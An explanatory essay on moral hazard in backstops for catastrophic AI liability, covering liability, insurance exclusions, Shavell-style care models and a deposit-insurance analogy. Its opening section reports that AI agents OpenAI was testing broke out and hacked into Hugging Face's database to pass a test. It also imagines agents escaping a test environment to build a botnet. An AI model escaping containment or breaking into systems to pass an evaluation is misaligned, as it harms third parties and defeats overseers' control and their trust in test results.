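# Moral hazard in backstopping AI developers against catastrophic liability

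## Who pays when an AI accident costs more than the developer can pay

A backstop for AI liability is a promise by a government or a pool of companies to pay whatever part of the cost of an AI accident the developer and its insurers cannot. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large general-purpose models that thousands of other businesses build into their products, and one bad failure could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Supporters of a backstop want victims to be paid and insurers to stay in the market. The standard objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk or less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. By December 2026 the United States had adopted no such backstop for AI, though it has had them for nuclear plants and terrorist attacks for decades.

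### One accident, followed to the last payer

In a hypothetical accident, a team of AI agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, escapes a developer's test environment. The agents hijack millions of computers and knock out hospitals, ports and payment systems for several weeks, causing $500 billion in losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a similar accident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei was extrapolating from a real attack in July 2026 that hurt nobody and cost little. According to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked into the database of Hugging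 Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass the test.

The developer might not be liable for the $500 billion, meaning legally required to pay for the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who answers for a rogue agent or on how careful a developer has to be, and that a model's behavior depends on the user who deploys it as well as on the company that trained it. But suppose a court holds the developer liable for everything, and the developer has $40 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly. Its shares may have been worth far more the day before, but nobody would pay the old price for a company that had just lost a $500 billion lawsuit. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in, protects the investors' other property. Economists call a defendant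 like this judgment-proof, because a lawsuit can't recover more than the defendant owns.

An insurer charges a fixed premium and promises to pay losses up to a limit. The policyholder pays the first part of any loss (the retention), and the insurer usually passes on some of its own risk by buying insurance for itself, called reinsurance. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A policy of that size would pay 0.06 percent of the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly looked into captives, which are insurance companies that a firm sets up and owns to insure itself. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". Apart from any reinsurance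 it buys, a captive adds no money for victims, because its funds already belonged to the developer.

Victims of one lab's accident have no claim on other developers unless the labs have agreed to share losses or a law makes them share. No statute obliges the federal government to pay a developer's debts either, though few people would expect it to pay nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in the worst case, a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as terrorism insurers did after September 11. The imagined accident would do five times as much direct damage, so a president would be under enormous pressure to act.

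Victims bear whatever losses the developer and its insurers can't pay. If losses reach $500 billion, the $40.3 billion from the developer and its insurers would cover about 8 percent, and less once the developer's other creditors take their share. The developer's own customers may do worse than strangers, because many have signed a liability cap, which limits what the developer owes them however much harm it does. OpenAI's standard business terms, as quoted by CSIS, limit its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. On the face of those terms, a hospital that pays $2 million a year for a model could recover at most $2 million for a month of severe disruption. A hospital that never signed such terms could sue for all of its losses, though in this example it would collect only about 8 percent of them.

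### Five arrangements that share a name

People use "backstop" loosely for at least five ways of dealing with the $460 billion shortfall, which differ in who bears the loss.

A liability cap set by statute limits what the developer owes to everyone. It is hardly a backstop, because no one else pays the losses above the cap and the victims bear them.

Under a state indemnity, the government promises to pay the developer's liabilities above some amount. The victims get their money, and taxpayers pay the excess.

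Under state reinsurance, insurers sell policies to developers, and the government repays the insurers most of what they lose above a set sum. The state bears the larger share of a big insured loss at first, but a law can let it recover the money later through charges on policyholders. Victims still bear any losses above the policy limits.

In an industry pool, developers promise to pay for one another's losses, either by putting money in beforehand or by accepting a bill after an accident. If an accident costs more than the developer responsible can pay, its rivals pay the rest, up to the pool's limit.

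In the last arrangement, the government has promised nothing, but the developer, its lenders and its customers assume it would save the victims, or perhaps the company, from financial ruin. Taxpayers bear the excess if the government steps in, and otherwise the victims do. No one knows which until after the accident, and in the meantime no one charges the developer a premium for the expected support.

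Strictly speaking, a backstop is a promise to pay, so only the indemnity, the reinsurance and the pool are backstops. Actual schemes often combine several of the five arrangements, as the American law on nuclear accidents does. The table shows how each arrangement would split the imagined $500 billion, on terms chosen only for illustration.

| Arrangement (amounts in $ billion) | Developer | Insurers | Other developers | State | Victims |
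|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 459.7 |
| Liability cap at 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| State indemnity above 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 490 | 0 |
| State reinsurance: insurers sell 50 of cover, state repays 80 percent of their losses above 5 | 40 | 14 | 0 | 36 | 410 |
| Industry pool of up to 50 | 40 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 409.7 |
| Unwritten expectation of rescue | up to 40 | 0.3 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

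Moral hazard depends on how much the developer itself loses. The cap and the indemnity both cost the developer $9.7 billion and leave it in business, with the remaining losses falling on the victims under the cap and on the taxpayer under the indemnity. Reinsurance and the pool don't reduce the developer's loss here because the accident is large enough to take everything the company has. They would reduce it in a $45 billion accident. A developer with only $300 million of insurance would lose its whole $40 billion, while one with a $50 billion policy, which it could buy only because the state stood behind the insurers, would lose its retention and then face higher premiums. A backstop can therefore change what a developer stands to lose in accidents much smaller than those people usually have in mind when they argue for one.

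### What insurers would cover in 2026

The case for a backstop assumes that private insurance falls short, and for now it plainly does. On April 23, 2026, the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS, which relies on that report for its argument, adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would free the insurer from a claim if the plaintiff merely alleged that AI played a part. Approved exclusions may go unused, though. AIG obtained permission but has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

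A few specialists are instead writing policies that explicitly cover AI. CFC, a specialty insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Such policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers have reasons to hesitate. They usually judge a new risk by a checklist that the Swiss actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982, which includes how large a single loss could get and whether the insurer can see what the customer is doing. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied it to generative AI, which failed three of the nine criteria outright, strained five and cleanly passed one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a shorter version with six criteria, one of which covers intentional acts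 and moral hazard. The size and correlation of losses matter most for catastrophes. An insurer can survive thousands of car crashes because they happen independently. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. A defect in one model could hit all its users at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

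Two American law professors, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about whether AI liability can be insured will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Many existing policies already cover AI liability "silently", because their wording neither names AI nor excludes it. Cyber insurance also began with little explicit cover, and it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to grow in the same way. They want courts and insurers to treat each category of liability separately, so that problems in one need not spread to the others.

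For everyday claims they may well be right, although the exclusions that commissioners approved this year reduce the silent cover they rely on, and cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature. Their argument is much weaker for the $500 billion accident, which is about thirty times the size of the whole American cyber insurance business. Trout and colleagues are optimists too, and think that companies could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers coordinate. But for society-wide losses they look to a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, to catastrophe bonds (which pass the loss to investors) and to government backstops. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and has an interest in the market's growth, so the admission that some risks are beyond private insurers deserves some weight. The many contributors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, writing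 in a personal capacity.

Other proposals address the same gap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would increase the private coverage that pays first, without committing public money. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and phase it in. It describes the backstop as modeled on the nuclear law in one place and on the terrorism law in another. The difference matters because the nuclear law sends the excess to other reactor operators first, while the terrorism law sends it to the Treasury.

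### The "liability shield" that the Treasury refused

At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 15, 2026, a member asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent answered in part that it should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", and said the best way to guarantee safety is to hold the makers of AI liable for what they build. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports the full exchange. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) places it among a growing number of warnings from current and former officials against letting the companies shape their own regulation. On September 21, Bessent told CNBC that the labs were talking of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking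 the government for a "liability shield".

Bessent conflated an exemption, which would leave the loss with the victims, with an indemnity, under which taxpayers would pay. In the same interview, he also refused to let the government "take responsibility" in the labs' place, which would be an indemnity.

Neither one matches what Amodei had requested. In the September essay, he called on AI companies to slow down together and conceded that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Bracken quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The legal obstacle to such talks is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026) think the request is a ruse, but in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* they too treat it as a request for an antitrust exemption. Such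 a waiver would let Anthropic and OpenAI talk to each other, but it would not reduce what either owed after an accident. Bessent had a better case against OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

The administration has since relied on existing law. On September 29 President Trump gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House around an accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal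 experts Eastland consulted are less sure that current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough.

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would override state laws on the most advanced models and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk. Those provisions restrict what a state can do before an accident. Hashim, a severe critic of the draft, does not mention any ceiling on damages after one. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the draft put Anthropic on the defensive and that the company promised to revise the language on state laws. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles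 for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. None of them limits liability. By contrast, a bill from Senator Blackburn's office has a section on developers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers and a subtitle headed "Unconscionable Liability Limitations".

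Proposals for public money above the insurers' limits have come mainly from think tanks and insurance specialists, and the Treasury secretary has been refusing support that Anthropic does not request in its published essays. The refusal does not settle the issue, because it does not bind later governments. If lenders and developers expect a rescue anyway, the fifth arrangement is already in place.

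### Why banks are the place to look

Bessent's argument depends on the claim that developers will take more care to prevent accidents if they must pay for them. The main argument against every backstop depends on the same claim, because a developer might test its models for less time, release them sooner or spend less on containing them if the state or a pool will pay part of the bill. AI developers' past behavior cannot show whether this would happen, since none has ever drawn on a backstop.

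Banks already have a similar backstop. Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay a bank's depositors if the bank fails, so a public body covers losses that the bank's owners cannot. The United States has had a federal scheme since the 1930s, and many other countries adopted one later on different terms, so economists can compare the risks that banks took with and without it. Governments have also spent decades trying to limit the damage by charging riskier banks more for insurance, making owners keep more of their own money at stake, and stepping in before a weak bank collapses. Amodei's September essay cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI labs. If banks with insured deposits took no more risk than banks without them, the fear that a backstop would encourage AI developers to take more risk would look overblown. If they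 did take more, the size of the increase and the measures that reduced it would be the closest thing anyone has to a forecast for AI developers.

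## Moral hazard and the developer that cannot pay

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. People have less reason to prevent a loss when someone else will bear part of it, so a car owner with generous theft cover may stop locking the car.

The term "moral hazard" suggests a defect of character, though economists have tried for decades to remove that connotation. Mark Pauly wrote in 1968 that the problem has "little to do with morality" and that ordinary economic tools can explain it. The Incidental Economist's blog post *Moral hazard* quotes this line but argues that the term is still heavily ideological. Baker's *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996) observed that Americans were debating welfare, workers' compensation, tort liability and health policy in this language, when the underlying question was how far people who suffer are responsible for their own condition. The economic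 argument doesn't depend on bad character, because even a conscientious safety manager who learns that the company's exposure has halved has a weaker case for spending the next million dollars on testing.

### Adverse selection, fraud and empty pockets

Adverse selection is about who buys cover, while moral hazard is about how they behave once they have it. Suppose an industry pool offers every AI lab the same terms. Labs that know they are careless will find the offer cheap and join, careful labs will stay out, and the pool will fill with bad risks even though no lab has changed how it works. Compulsory membership solves this, as Trout (2024) argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, but it doesn't prevent moral hazard, because a lab that has to join can still cut its testing afterwards. The two are hard to tell apart in data, because if firms with cover have more accidents,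 the cover may have made them careless, or careless firms may have been more eager to buy it.

Moral hazard is harder to police than fraud. Fraud involves a lie or a deliberate loss, such as burning down a warehouse to collect the insurance, and insurers respond by refusing to pay. But a lab that halves the time its staff spend attacking a model to find weaknesses may tell its insurer openly and stay within the terms of its policy.

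The judgment-proof problem is the most important related problem here because it produces the same carelessness without anyone promising to pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the classic treatment. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they will treat a $100,000 harm like a $30,000 one. Some writers also call this moral hazard, which is right in a loose sense, since the victims bear the rest of the loss. But the gap between what a developer owns and the harm it could cause exists before any government offers a backstop, so only the additional carelessness can be blamed on the backstop.

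Shavell also distinguishes how much of a risky activity a person facing liability undertakes from how much care they take while doing it. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could cause billions of dollars of losses with a nuclear plant. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and it may run the plant less safely than it should. For an AI developer, activity means how many large models it trains, how many agents it runs and how widely it sells them. Care means the testing, containment and monitoring it does for each one. A backstop could affect either without affecting the other.

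### The case against a backstop, premise by premise

The moral hazard objection is an argument with three premises:

1. A developer takes less care when it bears less of the harm.
2. A backstop reduces the harm that the developer bears.
3. Nothing in the terms of the backstop restores the lost incentive.

If all three hold, the risk of a catastrophe rises.

Both theory and some evidence support a link between care and exposure to liability. Shavell proved it for strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm must pay for it however careful they were. In his model, people with very few assets take no care, and care rises with what they have to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling, as strong evidence that firms respond this way. Drillers and AI labs are different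 businesses, though, and nobody has measured how an AI lab's safety budget responds to its liability.

Whether a backstop reduces what the developer bears depends on how large a loss must be before the backstop starts to pay. Its terms can also increase what the developer bears, for instance if the price of cover rises with the developer's risk or if the state requires owners to keep more of their own money at stake.

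Supporters of a backstop also reply that the moral hazard objection works best against a developer that would otherwise pay for everything, and few developers could pay for a $500 billion accident. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, any plausible damages award would bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even larger. Trout uses the same reasoning to defend a statutory cap on developers' liability. Insolvency already caps what they pay, so a higher statutory cap combined with compulsory insurance would make them bear more of the cost than they do now.

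So the useful question is how much care a backstop removes from a developer that was already ignoring most of the harm.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. As in the previous section, one accident would cause $500 billion of harm. With no spending on safety, the chance of that accident is 4 percent a year. Each additional $1 billion a year spent on safety cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent, so if the developer spends *x* billion dollars a year, the yearly probability is 0.04 × e^(−x).

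The developer chooses *x* to make its own total cost as small as possible. That total is the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times *L*, the amount the developer itself would lose:

x + 0.04 × e^(−x) × L

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses this setup, where *L* is the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller, in billions of dollars. The developer does best to keep spending until another dollar of care saves only a dollar of expected loss. That happens when 0.04 × L × e^(−x) = 1, so the best level of spending is x = ln(0.04L), and the probability of an accident is 1/L. If *L* is $25 billion or less, even the first dollar of care costs at least as much as it saves, so the developer spends nothing and the probability stays at 4 percent.

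The table gives four cases. In the last three, the developer can pay $50 billion, a little more than the developer in the previous section could.

| Case (amounts in $ billion) | Loss the developer bears | Care per year | Chance of accident per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for everything | 500 | 3.0 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Developer can pay 50, no backstop | 50 | 0.7 | 2% | 10 |
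| Free backstop above 50 | 50 | 0.7 | 2% | 10 |
| Free backstop above 25 | 25 | 0 | 4% | 20 |

Supporters of a backstop can point out that the developer's inability to pay raises the risk tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 percent, while even the backstop above $25 billion only doubles it. Opponents can point out that the doubling does slightly more damage, since it adds $10 billion a year of expected harm and inability to pay adds $9 billion (last column).

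The backstop that starts at $50 billion doesn't make the developer less careful in this model, because the developer would lose everything it has in a catastrophe with or without it. Shavell makes the same observation about ordinary insurance. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim loses everything even with a $500,000 policy, so the usual moral hazard doesn't arise. A smaller one does, because paying a $30,000 premium leaves them with only $170,000 to lose. Similarly, if our developer paid a fixed fee of $5 billion for its backstop, it would have $45 billion at stake, and the yearly risk would rise from 2 to about 2.2 percent.

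The effect on incentives therefore depends on how the retention compares with what the developer could have paid anyway. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. In this model, a developer that could pay $400 billion would spend $2.8 billion a year on care and face a 0.25 percent risk. With the free backstop above $25 billion, its risk would rise sixteenfold, to 4 percent. A startup with $25 billion would spend nothing on care with or without the backstop. A single retention for the whole industry would therefore weaken incentives most at the companies best able to pay.

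Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, where a developer owes nothing if it took the care the law requires, because meeting that standard removes the liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely. If the standard is the ideal $3 billion a year, the developer with $50 billion would still ignore it, since its own best plan costs only $1.7 billion a year in care and expected losses. Only a developer with about $184 billion or more at stake would comply. A free backstop above $25 billion would then reduce care more than it does under strict liability, because a $200 billion company that had been meeting the standard would cut its spending on care from $3 billion a year to nothing. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, so nobody knows which rule is closer to the law.

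In Shavell's models, care is effort, which does not use up money, but the developer here pays for care in cash. The developer would have lost that cash anyway in an accident that bankrupted it, so care effectively costs it slightly less. MacMinn (2002) argued in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that this distinction matters in general, but Shavell notes that it matters less as accidents become less likely. Here it lowers the $50 billion developer's risk from 2 percent to 1.99 percent.

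A backstop can also affect whether a project goes ahead. Without one, the $50 billion developer expects to pay $1.7 billion a year for care and accidents combined, so it would shelve a project that earned $1.5 billion a year before those costs. With the free backstop above $25 billion, it would expect to pay only $1 billion and would go ahead, and the expected harm to other people would be $20 billion a year. With the backstop above $50 billion, it would still shelve the project. But even with no backstop, the developer would go ahead with any project earning more than $1.7 billion a year, although the expected harm is $10 billion a year.

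### What the example leaves out

Real companies lose more in an accident than the money they pay to victims, because customers leave, staff resign and regulators intervene. Suppose these losses cost the developer $50 billion, whoever pays the victims. The risk without a backstop would then be 1 percent, and the backstop above $25 billion would raise it only to 1.3 percent. The backstop does less harm in this case because nobody else can take over these losses.

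A company's owners also lose its future profits if it goes bankrupt. Economists call the value of those profits charter value. Suppose it is $100 billion, and that the owners would keep it if a backstop paid everything above $50 billion and the company could raise enough cash to carry on. Without the backstop, the owners have $150 billion at stake and the risk is 0.67 percent. With it, they have $50 billion at stake and the risk is 2 percent. The backstop that looked harmless in the table could therefore triple the risk if it saves the company as well as paying the victims. A law could avoid this by paying victims while letting the company fail.

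The formula also uses the true probability, while a developer acts on what its managers believe. Managers with $50 billion at stake who thought the risk was 1 percent when it was 4 percent would see no reason to spend anything on care. The risk would stay at 4 percent with or without a backstop, because they would be taking no care for it to discourage. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risk, because they hold back least.

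Competition between labs has a similar effect. If every billion dollars of testing also costs a billion dollars in lost ground to rivals, care is twice as expensive, and the $50 billion developer spends nothing on it even without a backstop. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that worry more about failing from low profits than from lawsuits take even less care than their limited assets would predict. Startups losing money to gain market share fit that description.

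Trout tests this by asking whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, or $80 billion. Trout's intuition is that they wouldn't, which suggests to Trout that other pressures matter more than the judgment-proof problem. The same intuition weakens the moral hazard objection, because developers who barely notice an extra $80 billion at stake may also barely notice when a backstop removes it. People who think liability strongly restrains AI labs should therefore worry about backstops, while people who think it restrains them only weakly should worry less and look for some other restraint. How strongly liability restrains labs is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate, and an intuition about two executives isn't enough to settle it.

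The formula also assumes that spending more on safety always reduces risk, and at a steady rate. Trout doubts this for the rarest disasters, and expects that raising a liability cap much above $200 billion would reduce activity without adding care. In the example, raising the amount at stake from $200 billion to $500 billion cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, but only because the formula assumes that the third billion spent on safety works as well as the first. The formula also leaves out lenders and customers, who may watch a developer less closely once the state stands behind it.

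### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The backstop in the example is free and comes with no supervision of the developer. A private insurer would charge for cover and could set conditions. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory full insurance leads to the ideal level of care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is, because every lapse raises the premium. If the insurer can't see this, the insurance removes all reason for care. He imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may skimp on training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

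Trout generalizes this by comparing an insured firm with the same firm uninsured, including whatever bad incentives it already has. Insurance weakens the firm's own motive to avoid accidents, but it also brings in an insurer that may inspect the firm, set safety conditions, fund research or refuse to pay for recklessness. Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts outweigh the lost motive and harm falls, and a "net hazard effect" if they don't and harm rises.

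Insurance can have a net regulatory effect only when the firm was taking the wrong amount of care to begin with. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers the whole street saves on the neighbors' claims too, so it has more reason to pay for fireproofing than any one homeowner has.

Trout thinks AI developers have plenty of room to improve their safety. Each lab pays for safety research that its rivals can copy, and each would rather the others paid to prevent an "AI Three Mile Island", a disaster at one company that turns the public against all of them. Trout found that judgment-proofness was a smaller part of the problem than expected. The big technology companies would easily survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as they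 stood in 2025, might not. Many more companies would not survive a $500 billion bill. Trout sees the most promise in insuring against catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because the market punishes developers least for those.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues from the history of cyber insurance that insurers won't make AI developers safer. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on expanding cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and charge less to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer discounts for good security. Their long questionnaires could show that a company used encryption, but not whether it had set the encryption up properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry,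 so a company that spent more on security paid much the same as one that spent less.

In a follow-up article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain why better methods didn't replace the questionnaires. An insurer that demanded intrusive checks risked losing the customer to one that didn't. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Some insurers also found it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce breaches. They brought in lawyers early to keep investigators' findings out of court, so useful information about what had gone wrong sometimes went unrecorded. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to be worse with AI, because few incidents become public, the technology changes quickly, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work. They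 would rather have governments require testing and incident reports in advance.

CSIS, which favors a federal backstop, agrees that insurers can't price moral hazard, because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. In Shavell's terms, AI is for now much closer to the case where insurance removes the incentive to take care.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout concedes that moral hazard is a real danger and that good results are possible but not guaranteed, but replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with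 making that measure standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers ask for it, but point out that a company can report using it while leaving its older accounts unprotected. Neither side gives a measurement of how many breaches the requirement prevented.

Trout's best point is that even a crude premium based on size goes up when a developer deploys more, so it discourages reckless expansion but doesn't reward careful testing. This is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's findings, since their criticism is about care. Insurance priced by revenue could slow a race between labs without making any model safer.

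The historical evidence that insurers reduce risk is suggestive at best. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. This shows that insurers can judge a rare risk with very little data, but not that they reduced it. Trout also credits insurers' inspectors with part of the 50 percent fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but machinery and safety practices were improving over the same period.

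Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a stake in this dispute. According to Trout's disclosures, the company did not fund the research behind the 2025 paper, which predates the job. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research, and Schwarcz, the chief skeptic, gave comments on the paper.

Whichever side is right about insurers, the developer must first be liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticize the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. A company that owes nothing for an accident has no reason to insure against it, so no insurer has a reason to inspect the company.

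Insurers must also have their own money at risk, which is why Trout expects them to be vigilant about catastrophes. A government backstop can remove most of that risk. In the reinsurance arrangement from the previous section, insurers sold $50 billion of cover but bore only $14 billion of the losses, and the state repaid the rest. Without the state, inspections that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save the insurers $500 million a year on average. If the state charged nothing for its cover, the same inspections would save them $140 million, so they would stop doing inspections that cost $300 million a year.

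## How deposit insurance changed the risks banks took

The worked example in the previous section used invented numbers, but deposit insurance has a long historical record. New York set up a fund in 1829 to protect the creditors of failed banks, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, and more than 100 countries now have a deposit insurance scheme.

### What the insurance is for

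Banks lend money for years at a time while promising depositors that they can withdraw it whenever they want. This works because few people want their money on any given day, so a bank needs to keep only a little of it in cash. If many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly for less than they are worth, and it may run out of money before everyone is repaid. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound before the run. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how this fear can cause a run, and how a believable promise to repay everyone prevents one by removing the advantage of being first. In their model the insurance costs nothing, because nobody runs and the insurer never has to pay.

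Deposit insurance does much to stop depositors from withdrawing their money. *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, 2024), a review of the research, describes a Danish reform that limited coverage, after which deposits above the limit fell by half. Hanc, in *Deposit Insurance Reform* (1999), calls the American scheme "enormously successful in averting banking panics". Hanc worked for the FDIC, but its success in preventing panics is not seriously disputed.

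Diamond and Dybvig's banks hold only riskless assets, so their model leaves no room for moral hazard. Real banks choose whom to lend to. Without insurance, depositors who see their bank making riskier loans will demand more interest or take their money elsewhere, a pressure economists call market discipline. Hanc points out that other companies with little money of their own also like risky projects, but their lenders charge them more, refuse to renew short-term loans or write restrictions into the contract. Insured depositors have no reason to do any of this. The bank's owners keep the profit if a risky loan succeeds, while the insurer takes most of the loss if the loan ruins the bank.

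### The guarantee as an option

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 100 to insured depositors, so its owners have no equity left. It can make cautious loans, which are equally likely to be worth 95 or 105 next year, or risky ones, which are equally likely to be worth 80 or 120. Both are worth 100 on average. With the cautious loans, the owners get 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. With the risky loans, they get 20 half the time, an average of 10. The insurer's average loss also rises from 2.5 to 10, because whatever the owners gain comes from the insurer.

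Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, showed how to price deposit insurance. A put option is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. The owners of an insured bank effectively hold one, because they can hand the bank's assets to the insurer, whatever those are worth by then, and the insurer will pay off the deposits. Merton valued this option using the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. Economists still use his method. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, for instance, applies it to insurance for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

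For a bank with assets of 100, insured deposits with a present value of 100 and one year to run, the formula reduces to

100 × [N(σ/2) − N(−σ/2)]

Here σ is the volatility of the bank's assets, roughly how far their value tends to move in a year, and N(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The guarantee is worth about 2.0 at a volatility of 5 percent and about 8.0 at 20 percent. The table also includes a bank that is already insolvent and one whose assets comfortably exceed its deposits. The shares are worth the assets plus the guarantee, minus the deposits.

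| Bank's assets (deposits are 100) | Guarantee, 5% volatility | Guarantee, 20% volatility | Owners' shares, 5% volatility | Owners' shares, 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 110 | 0.06 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 14.3 |

All three sets of owners gain from more risk if the premium stays the same. The insolvent bank's owners have the least to lose, because their shares are almost worthless if the bank lends cautiously, and only a gamble could get them anything back.

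From 1935 to 1989, US banks paid the FDIC at most 8.3 cents for every $100 of deposits, regardless of how they lent. At that price, a bank in the table with assets of 110 and a volatility of 5 percent would slightly overpay, since its guarantee is worth about 6 cents. At a volatility of 20 percent, it would pay the same 8.3 cents for a guarantee worth $4.30. A premium that rose with risk could in principle remove that gain.

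The option is also worth more the longer it lasts. If the insurer lets the bank with assets of 100 stay open for four years instead of one, the value of the guarantee rises from 2.0 to 4.0, even if the bank takes no more risk. American regulators made roughly this mistake in the 1980s, when they let hundreds of insolvent firms stay open at once.

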